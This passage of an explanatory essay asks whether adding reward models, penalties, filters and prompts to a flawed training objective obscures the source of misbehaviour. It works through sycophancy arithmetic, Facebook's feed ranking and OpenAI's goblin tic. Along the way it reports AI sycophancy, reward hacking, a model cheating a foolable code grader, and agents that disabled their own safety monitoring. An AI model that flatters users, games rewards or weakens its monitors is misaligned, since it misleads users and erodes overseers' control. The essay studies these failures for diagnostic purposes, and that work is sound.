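# Whether adding learned components to a flawed objective hides the source of misalignment

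## Objectives, reward models, filters and scaffolding

Developers build an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude from several parts, one after another. They start by training a neural network to predict text, then train it on example conversations. Next, they train other models to score its answers, train it again to raise those scores, and put classifiers, prompts and software around the result. Most of these parts learn their behaviour from data, and developers often add one because an earlier part turned out to reward the wrong thing. When the finished assistant misbehaves, finding the part that caused it is called attribution. It is an open question whether each added part makes attribution harder.

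Suppose a company wants an assistant that gives accurate and useful answers, but ends up with one that tells users their ideas are brilliant. This is a form of what researchers call sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, including agreeing with false claims. The fault could have entered at almost any stage of building the assistant.

### The objective

An objective is the quantity that training increases. In pretraining, the first stage, this is the probability that the network assigns to the next word of a text, which is easy to write as a formula. Nobody has such a formula for a good answer, so developers use a stand-in, most often the approval of people paid to compare answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the underlying assumption that what labellers reward in a controlled setting mirrors what users will want later.

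A misspecified objective is a training target that scores some unwanted behaviour above what its designers wanted. Suppose a user shows the assistant a business plan with a flaw in its budget. One answer points out the flaw, and another praises the plan's boldness and mentions the budget in passing. If raters choose the second answer because they enjoy the praise, rater approval is a misspecified objective, even though nobody at the company wrote that the assistant should flatter. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest two reasons raters might choose this way. An agreeable answer can feel kinder even to a rater who does not share the user's belief, and a rater who does share it will take the agreeable answer to be correct.

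An assistant with a misspecified objective can score very well on new examples, but the measure used to score it is wrong. This problem differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A freshly pretrained network only continues text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may well produce a question about the capital of Germany. Developers change this in post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good responses and train the network to reproduce those responses, using the same next-word objective as before. The early InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 such examples, according to Lambert, and the open Tülu 3 recipe used about a million, most of which came from other language models.

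The network can learn flattery at this stage, before any reward is used. If the example responses open with a compliment, it learns to do the same.

### The reward model

Comparing two responses asks less of a person than writing a good one, so the next part learns from comparisons. The assistant produces responses A and B to the same prompt, a rater picks one, and the developers gather many thousands of these choices. They then train a reward model, a network that predicts how good a response is. It is usually a language model with one small extra layer that outputs a single number, r. The standard way to connect that number to the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

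P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the scores are equal, a rater should be equally likely to pick either one, and if A scores 1 higher, a rater should pick A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it.

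The formula also converts choice rates into reward differences. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over a plain one of equal substance 60% of the time. The reward model that best fits these choices scores the flattering answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The raters' reasons don't affect this difference, since the training data contain only their choices.

Such gaps occur in real reward models. Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken view to a set of questions. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

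A bias toward flattery need not come from human raters, though. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers that differed mainly in how much they flattered. One of the samples begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" People chose the flattering version about half the time, and four trained reward models chose it at a similar rate. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. The test covered only 100 questions, but it suggests that a developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge could introduce a bias that the humans did not have.

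### Reinforcement learning

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses. One or more reward signals score them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A reward signal is any score used this way, such as the output of a reward model, the result of a software test or a limit on length. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response among the things its signals should capture, and acknowledges that "each one has its quirks".

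Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe the common way to combine such signals, a weighted sum. Developers normally subtract a KL penalty as well, a term that keeps the policy close to an earlier version of itself. For prompts x and responses y, training then aims to

maximise the average of [w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the earlier version, often the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two versions behave identically and grows as their behaviour diverges, and β sets how strongly that divergence is penalised. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty is there because a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.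 That would be reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

The penalty limits the damage from a flawed reward without removing the flaw, and the amount of damage depends heavily on β. If training reaches the exact optimum, the odds of one response against another equal their odds in the model before reinforcement learning multiplied by e^(score gap/β). In an example with the 0.41 gap from above and the reward model as the only signal, an assistant flattered in one response out of ten before reinforcement learning. With the same ratings and reward model, it ends up flattering in about 14% of responses if β is 1 and about 87% if β is 0.1.

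Shapira and colleagues trace the flattery to the learned reward, which reflects the raters' mild bias, arguing that optimisation can amplify a bias but does not create one. That seems right but incomplete, because a developer who had seen both runs could reasonably blame the choice of β, the setting that separates 14% from 87%.

Liu and colleagues found that when one goal is much easier than another, the policy often maximises the easy one regardless of how the goals are weighted. Praise is presumably easier to produce than a correct audit of a budget, so doubling the weight on accuracy might achieve less than the company expects. This is an extrapolation, since their experiments concerned tool use, mathematics and code. They also showed that GRPO, a widely used algorithm, loses information about which rewards a response earned, because it adds up each response's rewards and then rescales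 the totals within a group of responses to the same prompt. In a group of two where one response fails both of two tests, the other is reinforced by the same amount whether it passes one test or both.

### Adding a part instead of replacing one

The company then notices the flattery. The direct remedy is to gather new ratings without the bias and train a new reward model on them. But Shapira and colleagues call removing human bias at the source "often infeasible", and the old reward model captures much that the company wants to keep, so it is easier to leave that model in place and add a term.

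Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a small classifier on a reward model's internal activations to give each response a sycophancy score S. They left the original reward R unchanged but scored responses by R − λS, where λ is an adjustable weight. An open model then wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and they kept the highest-scoring comment for each poem. Under the original reward, choosing from more candidates made the comments depend more on whether the user had said they liked the poem, while under the corrected reward they depended on it less.

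In the arithmetic above, a penalty of 0.41 on every flattering answer cancels the gap, and the assistant again flatters in one response out of ten, whatever the value of β. The company's reward model still scores flattery 0.41 too high, and the penalty has to introduce an equal error in the opposite direction. Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result: where the reward would have increased sycophancy, the smallest sufficient penalty returns sycophancy to the base model's level. They warn that any practical detector of agreement is noisy, and that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors too.

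### Filters, monitors and scaffolding

The sycophancy classifier is a learned filter, meaning a trained classifier or judge that removes, penalises or blocks outputs or training examples. Rejection sampling also uses a filter during training. The policy writes several responses, a reward model ranks them, and only the best are used in another round of supervised fine-tuning. If the reward model tends to rank flattering responses higher, those responses enter the training data as examples to copy. Filters also work after release. Lambert mentions Llama Guard and WildGuard, which screen prompts and responses in chat applications, and the company could train a similar filter to catch gushing answers before users see them.

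A monitor is a learned filter that reads a model's actions or written reasoning and flags misbehaviour. For the flattering assistant, it might flag reasoning about how proud the user seems and how much praise would please them.

Scaffolding is the outermost layer. It consists of the prompts, tools, memory and additional models that developers place around a model so that it can work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. The terminology is unsettled: Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) uses "agent harness" for roughly the same thing, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* grew out of one contributor's complaint that explanations of "harness" and "scaffold" at a 2026 conference did not agree.

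The most familiar scaffolding is the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's first message. Developers often fix problems there because changing a sentence is far quicker than retraining. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests reading a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do before somebody told it not to. To curb flattery, for example, the company might add an instruction never to open with praise. Scaffolding can also make flattery worse. If a memory feature stores the user's high hopes for the business plan, the assistant can flatter those hopes in every later conversation.

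### Detection, suppression and attribution

Dealing with the flattery can mean detection, suppression or attribution. Detection is noticing that the behaviour occurs and measuring how often. Suppression is making it rarer. Attribution is finding which objective, dataset, component or combination of them caused it. A filter that blocks every compliment suppresses flattery completely without identifying its cause.

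OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which noticing a behaviour, finding its cause and correcting it came months apart. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, staff measured a 175% rise in ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin", which did not look especially alarming. After GPT-5.4, they traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before they found the cause, so the behaviour persisted in that model, and OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to its prompt in Codex, the company's coding tool.

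### Where the cause may lie

For the flattering assistant, the candidates are these:

| Place | How it could produce flattery |
|---|---|
| Stated objective | The company asks raters which answer users would enjoy most |
| Human ratings | The instructions ask for accuracy, but raters favour praise |
| Reward model | The ratings are sound, but the network has learned that warm wording goes with good answers |
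| Training data | The web text or the example responses are full of compliments |
| Optimiser | A low β, or a reward that is easy to earn, turns a slight lean into a constant habit |
| Scaffolding | The system prompt asks for enthusiasm, or memory supplies the user's own opinions |
| Combination | Two changes each leave flattery rare, and together make it common |

Even specialists find it hard to tell which component caused a failure. Shapira and colleagues note that earlier work often left it unclear whether the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or their interaction caused the rise in sycophancy after post-training. Lambert describes the link between particular training errors and particular failures as an open research question, and cautions against blaming training alone. For example, the system prompt was part of the reason chat models in 2023 refused to explain how to "kill"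 a Linux process.

A single name, such as sycophancy, may also cover behaviours with different causes. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models from five families, covering base models and the stages of post-training. Every base model showed deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Giving up a correct answer when the user merely objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained version. A company that blamed its reward model for both behaviours would be wrong about the first and might be wrong about the second, since post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning.

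One view is that added learned components hide the source of a misbehaviour because each new part adapts to the errors of the parts before it. The clearest example is a correction cascade, in which each model learns to correct the output of the previous one. A second view is that developers can still trace the source by comparing reward scores, datasets and successive versions of a model. A third view is that some failures have no single source. This may be true of the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

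## The case that added components hide the source

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) gives the fullest statement of the view that added components hide the source of a fault. It describes what a group of Google engineers learned from running prediction systems, the kind that decide whether to show an advertisement or mark an email as spam. The paper is about how much work these systems take to maintain, but it also bears on attribution, because engineers cannot safely change a part until they know what it is responsible for.

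### Technical debt

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared shortcuts in software to borrowing money. A team that patches over a problem ships sooner, but each later change takes more work, which is the interest on the loan. Such debt is sometimes sensible, but Sculley and colleagues worried about debt that compounds unnoticed. They argue that machine learning is especially prone to it because the debt lies in how the parts of a system depend on one another and may not show in the code of any single part. Standard programming tools can trace which pieces of code depend on which, but engineers had far fewer tools for tracing which models had learned from which data.

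A company that keeps a flattery-prone reward model and subtracts a sycophancy penalty takes on technical debt by putting off repairs to the reward model. Whether the penalty also hides the original fault depends on how it interacts with the reward model.

### Entanglement

A model that combines several inputs gives each one a weight that depends on what the others supply. If the values of one input shift and engineers retrain the model, the weights on all the others may change too. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They extend the principle to training settings, sampling methods, thresholds and the choice of data.

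Engineers usually attribute a behaviour by changing one part while holding the others fixed, which is hard when the parts are entangled. Suppose the company's reward model favours long answers, so engineers retrain it on data in which length no longer predicts the raters' choices. Flattery then increases. The new data may contain more flattery, or the network may rely more on warm wording now that length is no longer predictive. Retraining changed several things about the network at once, even though the change log records it as a single change.

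Ensembles, which are groups of models that vote, can also hide the source of a problem. Sculley and colleagues point out that improving one member can make the group less accurate if its remaining errors overlap more with the others'. Suppose three filters vote on 100 answers. Filter A is wrong about answers 1 to 10, B about 11 to 20 and C about 21 to 30, so the majority is always right. Engineers then replace C with a version that is wrong only about answers 1 to 5. The new C makes half as many mistakes as the old one, but A makes the same mistakes, so the majority now gets those five answers wrong. Anyone comparing the system before and after the change will blame the new filter, even though it is the most accurate of the three.

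### A correction cascade in numbers

A correction cascade begins when a team that has a model for one problem needs to solve a slightly different one and trains a small correction to the model, because that is faster than building a second full model.

In this example with illustrative numbers, q is an answer's quality and f is its flattery. The base reward model gives q + 0.5f, and a learned correction adds −0.5f, so the total is q. There are three candidate answers to the business plan: a blunt audit (q = 1.0, f = 0), a kindly worded audit (q = 1.1, f = 0.4) and a gushing answer that skims over the budget (q = 0.9, f = 1).

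| Situation | Total | Blunt | Kind | Gushing | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone | q + 0.5f | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Gushing |
| Base and correction | q | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | Kind |
| Repaired base, old correction | q − 0.5f | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Blunt |
| Unfamiliar prompts | q + 0.4f | 1.0 | 1.26 | 1.3 | Gushing |

When somebody repairs the base so that it scores q, the total becomes q − 0.5f, which penalizes warmth, and users complain that the assistant has turned cold. If an engineer then switches off the correction, the kind answer wins again, so the correction appears to be the source of the problem. Before the repair, the same test would have suggested that the correction was not at fault, because switching it off would have brought back the gushing answer. Both results are accurate, but they show how well the correction fits the current base, not where the problem began.

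The unfamiliar prompts might be legal questions, which were missing from the correction's training data. On these, the correction supplies only −0.1f, so most of the base's +0.5f remains. Because the assistant behaves well on business plans but flatters people about their lawsuits, the legal setting looks like the source, even though the base has the same +0.5f in both settings.

A hurried team would now train a second correction that adds −0.4f on legal questions. The total returns to q, but any repair made alone then makes it worse. Repairing the base gives q − 0.5f, extending the first correction to its full −0.5f gives q − 0.4f, and deleting the second correction gives q + 0.4f. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock. The team can get out of it only by changing several parts together, which requires knowing how they interact.

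In the same arithmetic, though, the base's own score is +0.5f on every prompt, familiar or not. The cascade misleads people who look only at the total, even if they switch off one part and look again, but it hides much less from people who record each stage's output.

### Undeclared consumers, unstable inputs and feedback loops

Developers can record every stage only if someone knows what the stages are. They may not know about an undeclared consumer, which is a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. For example, one team might write its sycophancy classifier's scores to a shared log, and another team might use that log to choose example conversations for fine-tuning. When the first team recalibrates its classifier, the second team's next model behaves differently, and the second team won't find the cause in that model's records.

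An unstable data dependency is an input whose behaviour changes over time, often because it comes from another model that gets updated. Sculley and colleagues describe a signal that was always miscalibrated. The model that uses it has probably adapted to the error, so correcting the signal causes sudden problems. For example, if an AI judge rates flattery 0.2 too high, a team that wants to block anything above 0.5 will learn to set its filter at 0.7. Once the judge's owners correct it, an answer with a true flattery score of 0.6 passes the filter. The timing makes the judge look at fault, but the judge is now accurate and the remaining error is in the filter's threshold.

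Feedback loops put part of the cause outside the system. A model may directly influence its own future training data, as happened in a way with OpenAI's goblins. In a hidden loop, two systems affect each other through the world. Sculley and colleagues imagine one system choosing the products on a web page and another choosing the reviews. Improving the first changes what people click, and the second learns from those clicks. Slow loops are the hardest to detect because months may separate a change from its effect.

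### Facebook's feed ranking

Facebook's News Feed had most of these features, and outsiders can check the argument against this deployed system using the documents that former product manager Frances Haugen gave to Congress in 2021. In January 2018 the company began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, presented the change as a way to strengthen bonds between friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found in the internal documents that the company was also motivated by a decline in comments and other engagement through 2017. Under the point system, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a significant comment or reshare 30.

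The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* reconstructs the formula roughly as follows:

score = sum over interaction types of (weight × predicted probability of that interaction), adjusted for how close the user is to the poster

A trained model supplied the probabilities and people chose the weights, so the part of the objective most open to blame was a short list of numbers that staff could read.

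*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) quotes a Facebook employee's early warning that favouring "controversial" posts might let in spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. That April, Facebook introduced a mechanism to demote posts with unusually many angry reactions, but each such reaction still counted as four likes in the main score, so the same click could both raise a post's score and contribute to its demotion. The documents do not make clear where Facebook used this mechanism or what it achieved.

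Other demotions relied on algorithms that detected harmful posts and could cut their scores in half. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Even when the classifier flagged one of these posts and its score was halved, the post stayed at the top of the feed. Somebody who saw it there might reasonably have concluded that the classifier had missed it.

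Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5 likes in 2020, and in September it set "angry" to zero. According to Merrill and Oremus, company data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while activity on the site did not fall. This is decent evidence that the weight had been doing harm, because Facebook changed the suspected cause directly. The evidence is weaker because the same adjustment also raised "love" and "sad" to two likes and stopped counting single-character comments. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the emphasis on anger, because the original boost applied to all five new emoji. Angry reactions were also rare, at 429 million a week against 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, they would have added only about 2.1 billion points, compared with 63 billion from likes, so any large effect must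 have come from posts where angry reactions were concentrated.

The source was mostly not hidden in the case of the ranking weights. Hagey and Horwitz describe data scientists tracing the louder angry voices to the heavy weighting of reshared material, and BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed Facebook in autumn 2018 to blame the new ranking for rewarding divisive posts. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on fixes, proposed removing a boost for posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares. She recorded Zuckerberg's position as "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Her team had identified the cause well enough to act on it, but the company's other aims stood in the way.

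Staff could also separate the effects of different parts. The plan for the internal *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* assigned three test groups different changes in how reshares were handled, with a fourth group as a control, to find which change best reduced inflammatory content in countries at risk of violence. The learned components around the formula did not prevent this ordinary controlled testing.

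The additions were harder to debug. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) describes a surge of misinformation that engineers noticed in October 2021. The feed was promoting posts it should have demoted, and views of repeat offenders' posts rose by as much as 30%. Engineers could not find the cause at first, and the surge faded and returned until they fixed the fault the following March. Facebook traced it to a software bug from 2019 that had no noticeable effect for two years, so a search through recent changes could easily have missed it. The bug supports the modest claim that more parts mean more places to look, but it does not show a learned component adapting to an earlier error and concealing it.

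Publishers and politicians also adapted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. This is a hidden feedback loop. A rise in angry posts after 2018 combines what the formula promoted with what people wrote to suit it, and reading the weights cannot separate the two. Effects further from the feed are even harder to attribute. Facebook argued in a memo defending the 2018 change that political polarisation in the United States predated social media by decades, which may be true but does not settle whether the ranking made the feed angrier.

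Facebook had begun testing less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts in August 2021, before these disclosures. After them, it removed those predictions' weight for civic topics entirely, according to an internal document quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*. Complaints about misinformation then climbed, and donations through Facebook's fundraisers fell in the first half of 2022. The demotion bug seems to have been active for part of that time, so the complaints have at least two possible causes. These accounts stop in 2022, and Facebook did not publish its weights, so they do not establish what the feed rewards today.

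Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* lists a post by an employee who missed an internal tool for understanding why a given post ranked where it did. Staff had evidently been able to get such explanations until the tool went away.

### From prediction systems to reward models

Sculley and colleagues report engineering experience. They don't count incidents or compare systems with and without cascades, and they concede that technical debt provides no "strict metric" to track over time. Their claim is also weaker than the view that added components hide the source. They write that a correction makes later improvements to the base model much harder to analyse. This leaves open whether an engineer with enough time and access could still analyse them.

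Some of the argument applies almost unchanged to reward models. Papadatos and Freedman's corrected reward, R − λS, is a two-stage correction cascade. It is fragile because retraining the reward model may change the meaning of the internal activations that the classifier behind S uses. But developers who keep both models and a sample of responses can rescore the sample at any time and examine R and S separately.

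Engineers can log each stage of a spam filter whenever an email arrives, but they cannot separate the effects of each reward term in a trained policy this way. The policy learned from the total reward, and its weights do not record which term changed them. Where the penalty exactly cancels the bias, training does not push the policy toward flattery, so the policy provides no evidence that the reward model was wrong. This seems to be the best reason to think the 2015 argument applies more strongly to language models than to the systems that inspired it.

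Optimisation also amplifies residual errors. In a system that only ranks answers, a residual 0.4f on unfamiliar prompts changes the order of answers with similar scores. In a policy trained to the optimum with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the same residual multiplies the odds of an answer with one extra unit of flattery by e^(0.4/0.1), or about 55. The result could be a striking new behaviour in one setting, which can lead people to look for a cause specific to that setting.

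### The remedies and their costs

For correction cascades, Sculley and colleagues recommend either teaching the original model the correction directly, with extra inputs that distinguish the cases, or building a separate model. For the flattering assistant, the first option would mean retraining the reward model on better comparisons instead of subtracting a penalty. The company would then have no separate penalty that could become mismatched with the reward model. But engineers could no longer read the correction or switch it off, so the company would lose one way to trace misalignment to its source.

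They suggest versioned signals for unstable inputs. A team freezes a copy of the input and moves to a newer one only after checking it. A developer who uses an AI judge as a reward could likewise pin the judge's exact version. The frozen copy becomes outdated, and somebody has to maintain several versions, but an unchecked update to the judge can no longer cause a change in behaviour.

Leave-one-out tests remove each input in turn and retrain or re-evaluate the system without it. Sculley and colleagues propose them for finding inputs that contribute little, but they can also serve as a form of ablation for tracing a behaviour to its source. They can fail when inputs are redundant. If two reward signals both favour warm wording and either is enough to produce flattery, removing only one leaves the flattery in place, so the test identifies neither as a cause. Testing pairs would reveal the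 problem, but 20 signals make 190 pairs, and each test may need its own training run.

### Technical debt in language-model software

Recent studies have looked for technical debt in software built on language models, mostly by reading what programmers admit in their code comments. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compared 477 code repositories, split equally between language-model projects, older machine-learning projects and other software. A classifier flagged 3.95% of comments in the language-model projects as admissions of debt, compared with 4.10% in the older machine-learning projects and 3.23% in the other software. The researchers checked a sample of 377 flagged comments by hand and found that 166 were false alarms, so the small differences between groups are unreliable.

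Their finding about persistence is more useful. Programmers eventually removed about half of all admitted shortcuts in the language-model projects, but only 4.2% of those that were the first in their file. Early shortcuts tend to stay while programmers remove later ones, which resembles leaving a flawed objective in place. However, the rate was also 4.2% in ordinary software, so learned components do not explain it. One distinctive kind of shortcut, 6.3% of those classified, worked around problems in model software that the programmers did not control, such as the lack of an official tokenizer for Claude 3.

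*PromptDebt* (2025) examined 93,142 Python files and found that prompt configuration was the main source of debt specific to language models, which is consistent with the habit of patching behaviour in the prompt. Neither study measured whether debt made faults harder to trace, and comments record only the shortcuts that programmers know about. Selvanayagam and colleagues placed just 4% of the debt in alignment code, but a developer who has not noticed that raters reward praise would not leave a comment about it.

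In *OOM-RL II*, Liu and Chen (2026) describe a case in which missing records did prevent a diagnosis. They studied a live stock-trading system whose code had been largely revised by language-model agents under human direction. The system performed poorly in the spring of 2026 and then recovered strongly. Its code and configuration changed during the slump, so the recovery could not be explained simply as a fixed model outlasting a bad market. Nobody had kept a complete record of which version produced each recommendation, and Liu and Chen could not establish a unique technical cause. A language model that the team used as a critic was of limited help. In one instance, it proposed changing a date setting that did not control the relevant boundary in the mode then running.

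They propose linking every recommendation to the exact code, configuration, model files and data that produced it, and separately to what a human then did with it. This extends the versioned signals of 2015 to the whole system. They have not yet tested the protocol, and they caution that even a perfect record would identify only the version that acted. Finding out whether another version would have avoided the loss requires comparing the two.

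## The case that the source can be traced

The stock-trading team could not diagnose its system because nobody had kept a complete record of what ran when. A company that trains a language model can keep much better records, including the training data, the responses the model wrote during reinforcement learning, the score each reward signal gave each response, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals). On this view, learned components add to the evidence, because a reward model or a filter produces scores that somebody can examine later.

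Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that many surprising behaviours are "reflections of structure present in the training data" that developers did not mean to include. They find this reassuring because "if unintended behaviors have identifiable causes, they can in principle be fixed". Their evidence comes mostly from one open model, but OpenAI gives an unusually full account of its search for the source of the goblins in a commercial product.

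### From a verbal tic to a reward signal

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for particular verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked colleagues to include both words. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but did not pursue the matter for a few months.

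Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and staff looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including "Nerdy", whose system prompt instructed the model to be a playful mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had just picked up a trend from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

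These figures pointed to the Nerdy personality but didn't separate the effect of its prompt from the effect of its training. A prompt that asks for playful language might produce some mentions of goblins by itself. But mentions had grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that taught the model to follow personality instructions.

Staff then used Codex to compare reinforcement learning responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. Suppose the policy wrote 16 answers to one question and four of them mentioned a goblin. For each reward signal, an engineer can subtract the average score of the other 12 answers from the average score of those four. Because all 16 answer the same question, its difficulty or subject cannot explain the difference. A signal unaffected by creature words should give a positive difference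 in about half of the datasets. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave a positive difference in 76.2% of them.

The separate scores can show this if somebody has kept them or can rerun the reward models, but the policy's weights could not have shown it, for the reason given in the previous section.

The strength of the 76.2% figure as evidence depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI did not publish. The smallest number that gives this percentage is 21, with 16 positive. If the datasets are independent, a signal unaffected by creature words would be positive in at least 16 of 21 about 1.3% of the time. In an audit of 20 such signals, the chance of at least one reaching that level by luck would be almost one in four. That is not a serious worry here, because the usage figures had already pointed to the Nerdy personality before anyone examined its reward.

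The comparison identifies the reward signal but not which feature of the answers it rewarded. OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures. However, answers that mention goblins are probably more playful throughout, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. In that case the reward was doing roughly what its designers wanted, and the fault lay in the policy settling on one easy way to be playful. Removing only the goblin from an answer and scoring it again would help to distinguish these two explanations, but OpenAI's account does not mention such a test.

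### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions occurred without that prompt. To find out why, staff tracked mentions with and without the prompt during training. The two rates grew by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt had tripled from 2% to 6%, the rate without it might have tripled from 0.1% to 0.3%. OpenAI took this as evidence that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it.

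The second route was the reuse of responses as fine-tuning examples. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. This is the kind of feedback loop described in the previous section, but it ran through a dataset that OpenAI could search.

The two routes call for different repairs, and a controlled experiment suggests that the second may have mattered a good deal. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins. The system prompts they used included the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. They varied whether the models had first seen such answers with no system prompt at all:

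| Training | Goblins under the persona prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training only under a persona prompt barely spread the habit of mentioning goblins to other prompts. In a model that already mentioned goblins by default, the same training raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. This fits a history in which goblins entered OpenAI's general fine-tuning data and later training on the Nerdy personality strengthened the habit under all prompts.

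But these models learned from examples, while OpenAI's reward acted through reinforcement learning, which may spread habits more readily. When Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on coding problems with a grader that could be fooled, the model learned to cheat in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. But the training prompt described an expert programmer, which is closer to an ordinary assistant than a whimsical mentor is, and the same experiments found that behaviour spreads further when the training prompt resembles the model's default. So neither route can be ruled out for the goblins.

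Changing one thing at a time would have made the source easier to trace, but OpenAI needed to fix its product. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after which GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. It then removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Because it made both changes, nobody could tell from a later model that rarely mentioned goblins which change had been necessary. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did, so by then the habit no longer depended on that personality's prompt.

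A LessWrong post, *the goblins are the paperclips*, attributes the leak of a rewarded habit from one context into others to "a property of the training pipeline". On that reading, OpenAI found the source of the goblins, but any other habit rewarded under a single prompt could spread in the same way. The two explanations are compatible, and a company would need OpenAI's to remove the goblins and the post's to prevent future tics.

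### An easy case, found late

OpenAI published its explanation at the end of April 2026, more than five months after the first measurement. The delay is weak evidence of how well the cause was hidden, because nobody had thought the goblins worth investigating, and once staff compared the reward signals, the responsible one stood out immediately. But because of the delay, GPT-5.5 still had the habit and Codex needed its prompt instruction.

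The goblins were also unusually easy to count, because a text search can sort millions of responses by whether they contain the word. Sycophancy has no such marker, so a developer needs people or a trained judge to sort responses by flattery. If the judge mistakes warmth for flattery, the wrong reward signal will stand out. With agents that take many actions, it can be difficult even to describe the behaviour to be counted. In October 2026, OpenAI had no "satisfying explanation" for two incidents in which its agents weakened safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

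### Searching for misplaced behaviour

Murray and colleagues tried to find and trace odd behaviours that are harder to count. Their title refers to how developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, such as sets of coding problems, refusals and corrections. Each chunk teaches a behaviour but rarely shows when the model should not use it. If the coding problems happen to use formal vocabulary, the model may learn to respond to formal vocabulary with code.

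Their search tool, SURF, needs only the ability to send prompts to a model. It starts with a written description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a large stock of prompt attributes, such as "the query is in Russian". It then repeats a loop:

1. Draw up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits them all. A typical round produces 360 prompts.
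2. Send the prompts to the model under test, and have an AI judge score each response from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
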